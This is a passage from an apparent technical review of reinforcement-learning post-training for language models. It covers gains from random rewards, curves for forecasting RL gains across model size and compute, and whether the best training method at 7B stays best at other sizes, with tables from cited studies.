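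Researchers cannot trace Qwen2.5's response to random rewards back to its training data, but they can try to do so with Olmo 3. Mao and colleagues found that a 7B Olmo 3 model also began to gain from random rewards during mid-training, though later than OLMo-2 did. Tracing that effect to the data would show what can cause such a response, but not what caused it in Qwen.

### Predictions for an untested family

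Most of these explanations can be true together. A model may learn both memorised answers and code reasoning in pretraining, and clipping can then let noise strengthen either one. A good fit between model and task could itself come from leaked questions, useful habits or mid-training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the main studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

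The stronger versions do conflict. If leaked questions were the whole cause, random rewards wouldn't have helped on Operation or on newly generated arithmetic. If clipping were necessary, the unclipped runs in *Exploration vs Exploitation* shouldn't have improved. For a new model family, the explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What to check first | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
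| Leaked questions | Whether the model can complete truncated test questions | Meaningless rewards help on old tests but not on new ones |
| Useful habits | Which way of answering is most accurate, and how common it is | Any reward that makes the better way more common will help |
| Clipping | How often training reaches the clipping limits | Noise strengthens common habits, good or bad, and stops doing so without clipping |
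| Model-task fit | Pass@k on the task before training | Poor rewards can help any family on tasks that suit it, while other tasks need correct rewards |
| Mid-training | How much mathematics and worked reasoning the model has seen | More of it leads to larger gains from correct rewards, and sometimes from random ones |

The checks for leaks, habits and fit need no training, so even a small research group could run them before choosing a model. If a new model family then improved under random rewards only on old tests, leaked questions would be the likely cause. If it also improved on new problems, repeating the training without clipping would help separate the remaining explanations. Each condition would need many runs, because half of Mao and colleagues' eight runs from the same early mid-training version reached at least 59%, while the others added little to the average.

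## Do reinforcement-learning gains follow a predictable curve as models grow?

To predict how much a larger model would gain from reinforcement learning, or when further training would stop helping, researchers fit a curve to existing results and extend it to a larger model or a longer run of the same model. Both kinds of forecast have worked well over short ranges, up to about twice the model size or three times the compute. But the curves' coefficients differ between model families, so a curve fitted to Qwen2.5 doesn't predict how much Llama will improve.

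### From smaller models to a larger one

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and ran each configuration three times. To score the models, they held back 500 problems from the same collection and measured the error rate $L$, the share of those problems that a model gets wrong. The results followed

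$$\log L(N, X) = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N).$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $X$ is the amount of training, measured in either compute or training examples. $E(N)$ sets the height of the line for a model of that size, and the slope $k(N)$ is how fast the error falls as training continues. If $k$ is 0.1 and the error is 60%, ten times as much compute multiplies the error by $10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$, which brings it down to about 48%.

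Larger models had steeper slopes, but with diminishing returns:

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

$K_{\max}$ is the limit that the slope approaches as models grow, and $N_0$ is the model size at which the slope reaches half that limit. If $N_0$ were 7 billion, for example, a 7B model would learn at $1/(1+1) = 50\%$ of the maximum rate, a 32B model at $1/(1+7/32) \approx 82\%$ and a 72B model at $1/(1+7/72) \approx 91\%$. Going from 7B to 32B would raise the slope by almost two thirds, but going from 32B to 72B would raise it by only 11%.

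The values of $N_0$ that Tan and colleagues estimated for Qwen2.5 are higher, between 11.5 and 28.3 billion depending on the version and the fitting method. At these values, a 7B model reaches 20% to 38% of the maximum rate and a 72B model reaches 72% to 86%. The benefit of added size was therefore shrinking by 72B but had not disappeared. The largest model also isn't the best choice for every compute budget, despite its steeper slope. Each training step takes more compute with a larger model, and at low compute the 32B model was ahead of the 72B one.

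To test the formula, Tan and colleagues fitted it to the models up to 32B and calculated the slope for 72B. The predicted line followed the real results closely. They also fitted the formula using only the early part of each model's training. For the instruction-tuned models, the two sets of estimates imply nearly identical compute slopes at 72B, 0.1034 and 0.1032. For the base models, the slopes are 0.122 and 0.114, a difference of about 7%.

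This is a real but limited success for small-model research. The formula predicts only the slope. There is no equation for $E(N)$, so a researcher would still need some results from the 72B model to know how high to draw the line. The test also covers just one held-out size, only 2.25 times as large as the biggest model in the fit.

Estimates that agree at 72B diverge for larger models. For the instruction-tuned models, one fit has $K_{\max} = 0.144$ and $N_0 = 28.3$ billion, and the other has 0.128 and 17.3 billion. At 700B they would give slopes of 0.138 and 0.125. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only dense models and couldn't check the levelling-off above 72B, because Qwen2.5 has no larger model.

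Some of the apparent effect of size may come from the training set-up. Every model used the same learning rate and batch size, which may suit some sizes better than others. The problems were also ordered from easy to hard, based on how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them. Difficulty therefore rose with the amount of training in each run, and how hard a problem is for a 7B model differs from how hard it is for a 0.5B or 72B model.

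The curve was much less useful outside mathematics. Errors fell on other mathematics tests, from easy school problems to AIME, but barely changed on programming and science questions at any model size. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse as training continued, most clearly at 14B. A forecast of how well a 72B model will learn mathematics therefore doesn't predict its other abilities after the same training.

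### A longer run of the same model

The straight lines that Tan and colleagues fitted never level off. At their slope for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 0.037, halving the error would take more than 100 million times the compute, compared with about 800 times for the 72B model. Nobody can test the 7B figure, and a real run would probably stall long before using that much compute, so researchers need a curve with a ceiling to predict where.

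Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such a curve in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the experiments trained a dense 8B model on mathematics, after fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. Every 100 steps, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems held back from the training set and recorded the average pass rate. They described the result with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

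$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours. $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For the longest 8B run, the fitted values were $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$. At 50,000 GPU-hours, $(10{,}909/50{,}000)^{1.70} \approx 0.075$, so the model has made $1/1.075 \approx 93\%$ of its total gain. The same calculation at other points gives:

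| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued training to 100,000. The new results followed the prediction closely, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. They also tried a power law, which is common in pretraining research, $R_C = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. Fitted to the same data, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. When they left out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's estimate dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's was 0.645 with or without the early data.

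The sigmoid was clearly the better choice, but doubling the compute was a fairly easy test because the curve was already nearly flat by 50,000 GPU-hours. The second half of the run added only about 5% of the total gain, or at most 3 percentage points whatever the starting score. When Khatri and colleagues repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way, and they treat 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error. The run stopped improving roughly where the curve predicted, but this test couldn't have revealed a small error in the curve's shape.

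A second large run used Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that, like DeepSeek-R1, uses only some of its parameters for each token (17 billion in Scout's case). The researchers fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it up to 45,000. The later results again matched the prediction, though the fitted values imply that Scout had already made about 90% of its gain by 16,000 GPU-hours.

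### Why short runs can't reveal a ceiling

Forecasting is much harder from the steep part of the curve. Between 5,000 and 25,000 GPU-hours, the 8B curve in the table is almost a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Extending that line would give 106% of the total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 132% at 100,000, while the sigmoid gives 93% and 98%. A researcher whose run stopped at 25,000 GPU-hours would have little evidence for choosing between the line and the sigmoid.

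In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted straight lines instead of estimating ceilings. They point out that the sigmoid flattens only after very long training, so shorter runs can't identify its ceiling reliably. Most of their runs ended well before that point.

Most small-model studies also use runs too short to show where a method would stop helping, though they can show that it helps. Khatri and colleagues ignore roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because scores haven't settled into the curve by then. Pang and Wang's entire 7B run took under 200 GPU-hours, and the final 8B run in *Tulu 3* took 520. The comparison is rough because the GPUs were different.

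With enough data, the estimates are fairly stable. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted a similar curve to the share of problems a self-play method had solved so far. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. The researchers still treat such fits as an extra way to compare algorithms and rely mainly on long runs.

The curve also holds only if training doesn't break down. When Khatri and colleagues used a GRPO recipe based on DeepSeek's, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers reached the length limit. The curve fitted to early results had shown no sign of this. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) took the highest score before the collapse as the ceiling for unstable runs, which is a reasonable way to record what happened but not a forecast.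 Lee and colleagues' plain GRPO run on Llama, which deteriorated, wouldn't have fitted a rising curve either.

### What moves the ceiling

A ceiling estimated for one model might look like a limit on what that model can learn. Khatri and colleagues found that the recipe matters too:

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | Steepness $B$ | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
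| 8B, longer answers | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 8B, larger batches | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Allowing about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, as did increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048. Both changes also made early progress much slower. Scout's ceiling was 10 points above the standard 8B run's, and it passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But Scout differs from the 8B model in more than size, so the table doesn't show how much a larger version of the same model would gain.

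Using 32-bit precision in the model's final layer mattered almost as much as switching to Scout, raising the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. During training, one program generates the answers and another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small discrepancies can distort the update. The higher precision reduced these discrepancies.

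The choice of training objective also made a large difference. DAPO clips the probability ratio, much as GRPO does, and its ceiling depended heavily on the upper clipping limit. CISPO, which caps a token's weight but keeps the token in the update, reached a clearly higher ceiling with little tuning. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or scale the advantages, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

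These effects are not additive. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. On the 8B model, almost every version reached a ceiling within the margin of error of the full recipe's, including the version without the precision fix and the one that went back to DAPO's objective. But removing the precision fix made the full recipe worse on Scout, so an engineer who had tested only the 8B model might have dropped the fix as unnecessary.

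A different batch size or a numerical fix might raise a low ceiling at 7B or 8B, so such a ceiling is weak evidence of a limit on reinforcement learning in general. The ceiling in these curves also applies to the average pass rate, not coverage.

### Does the curve depend on the model?

Tan and colleagues later repeated their experiment on instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B. The same equations fitted well, with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 would mean the curve explained all of the variation. They concluded that performance scaling is "governed by the optimization process itself" and not by architecture-specific properties of the base model.

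The shared equation is good evidence that Llama's progress has a similar shape. The numbers in it are another matter. Putting the fitted values of $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ for compute into the formula gives these slopes:

| Instruction-tuned model | Slope, fitted to early training | Slope, fitted to smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.103 | 0.103 |
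| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.077 | 0.066 |

Qwen and Llama look similar at 7B and 8B, and Llama learns faster in one of the two fits. At 70B and above, Qwen's slope is 35% to 57% steeper than Llama's, a gap that comparing only the small models would not have led anyone to expect. Ten times as much compute would cut the 72B Qwen model's error by about 21%, compared with 14% to 16% for the 70B Llama model.

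Differences in method may explain the similarity at the small sizes, even though Qwen2.5-7B gained far more than Llama in the experiments of Shao and colleagues. Shao and colleagues used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with a prompt that probably understated its starting score. Tan and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models, which have less to learn about formatting an answer. They also measured the proportional fall in errors, while Shao and colleagues measured gains in percentage points.

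The Llama slopes are less certain than Qwen's. They are based on only four model sizes, with nothing between 8B and 70B, and the two smallest models come from a later release, Llama 3.2. Results for the 70B model also varied about three times as much between measurements as those for Qwen2.5-72B. The estimated gap between Qwen and Llama at 70B could easily be wrong, though all the large-model estimates for Qwen are above those for Llama.

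A high $R^2$ is also weak evidence about causes. Over a limited range, a straight line on logarithmic axes can approximate many smooth curves. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve with a floor on the error to their Qwen results, and it worked about as well. They also say that the values of $K_{\max}$, $N_0$ and $E$ depend on the test, so they are hard to interpret universally.

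Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether the starting model affects the curve. They trained small language models to play chess, writing moves instead of words. The models all had the same type of architecture and ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained them on human games, fine-tuned them on example lines of play and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles, so they could vary the amount of pretraining while keeping the later stages the same.

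For each model, they fitted the straight line

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss (its error in predicting the next token) predicted how well it would score after a given amount of training. The slope $b$ rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

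The same pattern appeared in a 1B model trained on mathematical text. Its versions had seen between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and those that had seen more scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. Since the architecture, parameter count and training algorithm stayed the same, the difference must come from what the model had learned beforehand. Chess models and a single 1B mathematics model differ greatly from Qwen2.5-72B, so the exact relationship may not carry over, but the experiment shows that optimization alone doesn't determine the slope.

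Someone using a 7B model as a stand-in can reasonably start by assuming that the curve has the same shape for another model family, but its slope and height need to be measured again. This fits the OctoThinker result, in which extra mathematical training made Llama respond to reinforcement learning much more like Qwen.

### Predicting the gain before training

It takes less compute to look for signs of a model's potential before reinforcement learning begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained models from different points in pretraining, and those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared models after supervised fine-tuning. Pass@k for large $k$ and the loss on examples that the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning could both identify promising starting points that pass@1 missed. These signs help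 researchers choose between models, but they don't directly give the size of a gain.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, tried to predict the actual scores. They start from the observation that a base model can often match its trained version if it gets more attempts or a better sampling method. If the trained model makes $N_{\text{RL}}$ attempts at each problem, they estimate the number of attempts that the base model needs as

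$$N_{\text{Base}} \approx \alpha\, N_{\text{RL}}^{\,\beta}.$$

The prediction for the trained model is then the base model's pass rate with that many attempts. The multiplier $\alpha$ varies between models, while $\beta$ depends on the type of test and is 0.6 for MATH-500 and 1 for tests of science and instruction-following.

If $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.6, one attempt by the trained model is equivalent to two by the base model. Sixteen attempts by the trained model are equivalent to only $2 \times 16^{0.6} \approx 10.6$ by the base model, which the method rounds to 8. The trained model's large advantage on a single attempt therefore disappears when both models get many attempts.

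On Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points across four tests. A much simpler prediction, the base model's own score when it always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), was off by 3.7 points. Sun and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between the two.

The harder question is whether settings found on Qwen2.5-7B work for other models. These are the average errors, in percentage points, when the researchers reused them directly:

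| Model | Greedy prediction | Settings from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 10.2 |

The settings transferred well to a model twice the size in the same family, fairly well to the mathematical version, and badly to the 1.5B model. For Llama, which is almost the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, they did worse than the greedy prediction. Adjusting a single number using the model's own MATH-500 results from before and after training cut the error for Llama to 3.7 points.

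Sun and colleagues also estimated the adjustment from a base model's samples, using what they had learned from the other models. The average error across seven models was 4.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the greedy method. On three more models trained with other recipes, the version of the rule calibrated on MATH-500 had errors between 3.3 and 4.9 points. On four new tests, the average error for the original seven models was 5.0 points, with the largest errors for Qwen2.5-1.5B (9.4) and Llama (5.9).

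The ten models belong to four families, but seven of them are versions of Qwen2.5, so the averages mostly reflect how well the method works within one family. An error of 4 or 5 points is also large compared with many gains. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by about 13 points. A forecast this accurate could be used to tell that gain from no gain, but not to reliably pick the better of two recipes that differ by 3 points.

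The predictions also got worse beyond the original range of 1 to 16 attempts. On AIME, the error averaged 12.5 points for more than 16 and up to 256 attempts, because the rule gave the base model two attempts no matter how many the trained model had. Sun and colleagues describe the method as a way to study what training changes, not as a universal predictor.

Existing trained versions of a model may predict the gains from a new training run better than the base model does. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) looked at problems that two 1.5B Qwen models solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts. Independent training runs tended to improve on the same problems, and existing trained models predicted those improvements better than measurements taken before training. This helps with popular models that have many trained versions, but less with new families, where a forecast would be most useful.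 Part of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came from learning to finish with a boxed answer.

### How far the predictions reach

The main tests of both curves used problems from the same collection as the training data. Khatri and colleagues did this to follow the usual practice in pretraining research. Scores on other tests usually rose too, but with small batches they stalled while the score on held-back training problems kept improving, so the stall wouldn't have appeared in the predictable curve. Cheng and colleagues found that forecasts of outside benchmark scores at nearly twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

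Predictions can also go out of date as training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best accuracy that developers typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits the relationship to older models and tests it on newer ones. On four of six tasks, the share of newer models that scored below this estimated boundary was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. But in mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept rising. A curve based on models from Qwen2.5's time could therefore underestimate what a newer model of the same size can do in mathematics, the subject that most reasoning research uses.

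The most demanding test so far used agents that play video games. In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted curves to runs of up to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations and checked the curves' predictions at 10 and 100 times that amount, extrapolating much further than the language-model studies did.

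The accuracy of the forecasts depended on how the researchers measured performance. Predictions of the average game score were poor, especially in Craftax. So Zheng and colleagues also gave each agent an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on how often it outscored other agents on the same game levels. Predicted ratings at 10 times the compute were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in win rate, too high in one game and too low in the other. At 100 times the compute, both were too high by about 11 points, though still a useful guide.

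The ranking of two model sizes also changed with compute in Craftax, where the larger model was ahead at $10^{14}$ operations, behind at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and ahead again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were switching from fighting enemies to finding the entrance to a dungeon, which earned more reward. If so, the larger model's extra capacity was little use because the agents were replacing one skill with another, while the smaller model could get more practice from the same compute.

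These agents were much smaller than language models and learned without pretraining, so the same reversal may not occur in RLVR. But the reversal happened within a trend regular enough to predict the best model size at $10^{18}$ operations to within 3%. A researcher who had compared the two sizes only at $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations would have picked the wrong one for a longer run.

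## Is the best training method at 7B also the best at other sizes?

Comparing training methods on a small model helps an engineer choose one for a larger model only if the best method is the same at both sizes. The ranking of reinforcement-learning methods often changes between model sizes, although size is only one of the reasons. Small-model experiments are more reliable for ranking pretraining datasets, correctly predicting which of two datasets is better for a larger model in about four out of five comparisons.

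### Measuring whether two rankings agree

A method ranking is the order of competing methods by result. To compare the rankings at two model sizes, take every pair of methods and check whether the same one is ahead at both. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, summarises the result:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods, $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order at both sizes, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that agree is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.6 means that the same method wins at both sizes in 80% of pairs.

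Tau treats a 0.1-point lead the same as a 10-point lead. It also means little when there are few methods. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would be exact opposites one time in six.

### Three algorithms for planning trips

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to plan trips. The models use six search tools to look up flights, hotels and other details, then write an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement, such as the traveller's budget. The original models almost never managed this, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on 1,198 successful examples from a larger model.

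They then continued with GRPO or one of two variants that put more effort into exploration. DAPO discards groups of attempts that all earned the same reward. ARPO looks for points where the model is uncertain and starts extra attempts from there. The success rates on 1,000 test trips, in percent, were:

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 37.5 |
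| 3B | 12.2 | 48.2 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| 7B | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 58.3 |

All three pairs change order between 1.5B and 7B, so tau is −1. It is −0.33 between 1.5B and 3B, and 0.33 between 3B and 7B.

The complete reversal depends partly on DAPO's one-trip lead over ARPO at 7B. GRPO's change of position is better supported. GRPO trailed both variants by about 7 points at 1.5B and led them by more than 4 at 7B, while the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 2 points. That error doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be larger.

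### When every attempt fails

GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, which happens far more often with weak models. In groups of 16, the chance that all attempts fail is $0.99^{16} \approx 85\%$ at a success rate of 1%, but only about 3% at a rate of 20%. Methods that force exploration can therefore help weak models most.

Wu and colleagues used groups of 8 attempts at the same trip. At the average success rates before reinforcement learning, about 56% of groups would contain no successful plan at 1.5B, 35% at 3B and 17% at 7B. The true shares were probably higher, because trips vary in difficulty and attempts at the hardest ones almost always fail. But the 1.5B and 3B models could get partial credit, for example by following all the common-sense rules. The 1.5B model followed them all in 15.4% of its attempts before reinforcement learning, so it could still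 learn from many groups without a successful plan.

This explains why extra exploration would help less as models improve, but not why GRPO would overtake the other two methods. If a 7B model explores enough by itself, as Wu and colleagues suggest, all three should perform about equally well.

The choice of reward may account for some of the reversal. The algorithm comparison used one reward at 1.5B and 3B and a different one at 7B. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues had tested four rewards with GRPO, with these success rates in percent:

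| What earns credit | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each requirement met, plus bonuses for complete categories and full success | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Complete categories and full success | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Full success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Each requirement at first, then full success only | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The comparison of algorithms used the second reward at 1.5B and 3B and the first at 7B, so GRPO was trained with its worst reward at 1.5B and its best at 7B. With its best reward at 1.5B, GRPO came within 3 points of ARPO's score. DAPO and ARPO might also have improved with other rewards, so a fair test would need every combination of algorithm and reward at each size.

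The ranking of rewards also changed with model size. The staged reward in the last row was best at 1.5B and 3B but worst at 7B, and tau between the 3B and 7B rankings was −0.67.

Changing the test reordered the rewards as much as changing the model size did. When Wu and colleagues had the 7B models answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, tau between the ranking of rewards on this test and the ranking on trip planning was also −0.67. The most detailed reward, which had produced the best trip planner, now came last with 36.7%, below the 41.9% the model had scored before reinforcement learning.

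### Methods that preserve variety

Other methods control exploration through entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy, which makes the model's answers more alike and leaves it fewer alternatives to learn from.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and five variants, most of them designed to manage entropy. Besides accuracy on five mathematics tests, they measured how many distinct ways of solving a problem each model kept. They grouped correct solutions by strategy and compared the effective number of strategies with the untrained model's. All the scores below are percentages:

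| Method | Average accuracy, 3B | Average accuracy, 7B | Pass@64, 3B | Pass@64, 7B | Strategies kept, 3B | Strategies kept, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.43 | 31.69 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 24.38 | 33.44 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.75 | 28.56 | 93.2 | – | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 23.35 | 35.72 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.78 | 30.97 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
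| GTPO | 24.03 | 31.37 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 85.9 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that no final ranking was stable across model sizes and measures. For average accuracy, the rank correlation (tau) between 3B and 7B is −0.2. Clip-Cov ranked first at 3B but last at 7B, so an engineer who tested only the 3B model would have chosen the worst method for 7B. Its 7B run later collapsed, and the table uses a version saved before that happened. By step 4,000, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.2%, and its answers ran to the length limit without finishing. Because almost every attempt then failed, training gave the model little help in recovering.

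However, the accuracy ranking at 3B is not very reliable. One more correct answer on one AIME exam would raise a method's average by 0.67 points, and only 0.40 points separate second place from fourth. Yu and colleagues also trained each model only once.

The rankings at the two sizes agree much better in the other columns. For strategies kept, the methods rank in the same order at both sizes, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. For pass@64, tau is 0.8 across the five methods with scores at both sizes. In this experiment, the 3B results predicted how much variety a method preserves well, but were poor at predicting which method would score highest.

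A study by researchers at Apple and MIT used larger models and repeated each training run three times. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. Two of the methods, ADAPO and REPO-R, were their own, and both adjust training to keep entropy steady. RLOO uses each batch of attempts for only one update, while the others reuse it. LOOP is almost the same as GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The average success rates on the normal test tasks, in percent, were:

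| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPO | 53 | 78 | 73 |
| RLOO | 53 | 77 | 72 |
| DAPO | 51 | 73 | 74 |
| REPO-R | 49 | 73 | – |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 48 | 71 | – |
| GSPO | 56 | 69 | – |
| GRPO | 46 | 67 | – |
| LOOP | 40 | 66 | 75 |

Within Qwen3, training methods ranked fairly similarly at 8B and 32B. Of the 28 pairs of methods, 21 kept their order, 5 reversed and 2 included a tie, for a Kendall's tau of 0.57. All five reversals involve GSPO, which clips the probability ratio for a whole answer instead of token by token. GRPO and LOOP came last at both sizes.

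Switching from Qwen3 to the older Qwen2.5 changed the ranking of the methods more than quadrupling the size of Qwen3 did. Between Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, five of the six pairs of methods reversed order, and LOOP went from last to first. The four Qwen2.5 scores are within 3 points of each other on 168 tasks, so their exact order is uncertain, but LOOP clearly no longer trailed ADAPO by 12 points, as it had on Qwen3-32B.

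The algorithms also affected entropy differently in the two model generations. GRPO and LOOP reduced it early on Qwen3 but not on Qwen2.5-32B, where RLOO reduced it instead. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B completed nearly 40% of the tasks, while the Qwen3 models completed under 10%. Petrenko and colleagues concluded that the base model strongly affects how entropy changes, whatever the algorithm.

The better method also depended on the task. GRPO had trailed ADAPO by 11 points on AppWorld, but with Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, it scored 51% to ADAPO's 46% when answers were limited to 4,096 tokens.

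Even the number format could change a method's behaviour. With the usual 16-bit format, DAPO lost entropy on Qwen3-8B. Entropy rose after Petrenko and colleagues switched to a more precise 16-bit format and stopped the software from rounding the model's outputs. In fewer than 0.1% of cases, the rounding had changed whether a token was clipped. Two laboratories with different numerical settings could therefore rank the same algorithms differently on the same model.

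### A reversal that is mostly formatting

The largest reversal comes from methods that learn from existing answers. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The methods included supervised fine-tuning and several forms of preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), and SimPO is a variant of it that doesn't need a reference model.

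Of the five methods Li tested at both sizes, supervised fine-tuning scored highest at 1.5B (54.4%) and SimPO scored lowest (38.7%). At 7B, SimPO scored highest (85.8%) and supervised fine-tuning scored lowest (76.4%). Nine of the ten pairs of methods changed order between the two sizes, so Kendall's tau is −0.8.

However, these scores come from a strict check that requires answers in a particular format. Li also used a more flexible check, which lowered SimPO's 7B score by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raised supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9 points to about 80.3%. (A flexible check can lower a score by picking up the wrong number.) The gap between them shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6, so the ranking at 7B mostly reflects which methods teach the model to format its answers as required.

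Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. To check that LoRA hadn't caused the reversal, Li tried it at 3B and got almost the same scores as with full training. But the 3B models had severe formatting problems. The untrained one scored 62.9% on the flexible check and 10.7% on the strict one, so the comparison is weak evidence of how LoRA affects mathematical ability.

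The study also doesn't show where reinforcement learning would rank at 7B. A version of GRPO scored slightly below the best methods at 0.5B and ranked first at 1.5B, with 58.0%, but Li didn't run it on the larger models because it needed twice as many GPUs.

### One learning rate for every size

Researchers often use the same settings for every model in an attempt to make comparisons fair. This alone can make results differ between sizes, because the best learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) may depend on the model.

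Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers who negotiate contracts with another language model. A deal scores between 0 and 1 according to its value to the seller, and failing to reach one scores −0.3. They trained each model once at a shared learning rate and once at triple that rate:

| Model size | Score before training | Gain at the shared rate, 104 steps | Gain at triple the rate, 56 steps |
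|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.423 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.078 | 0.080 |

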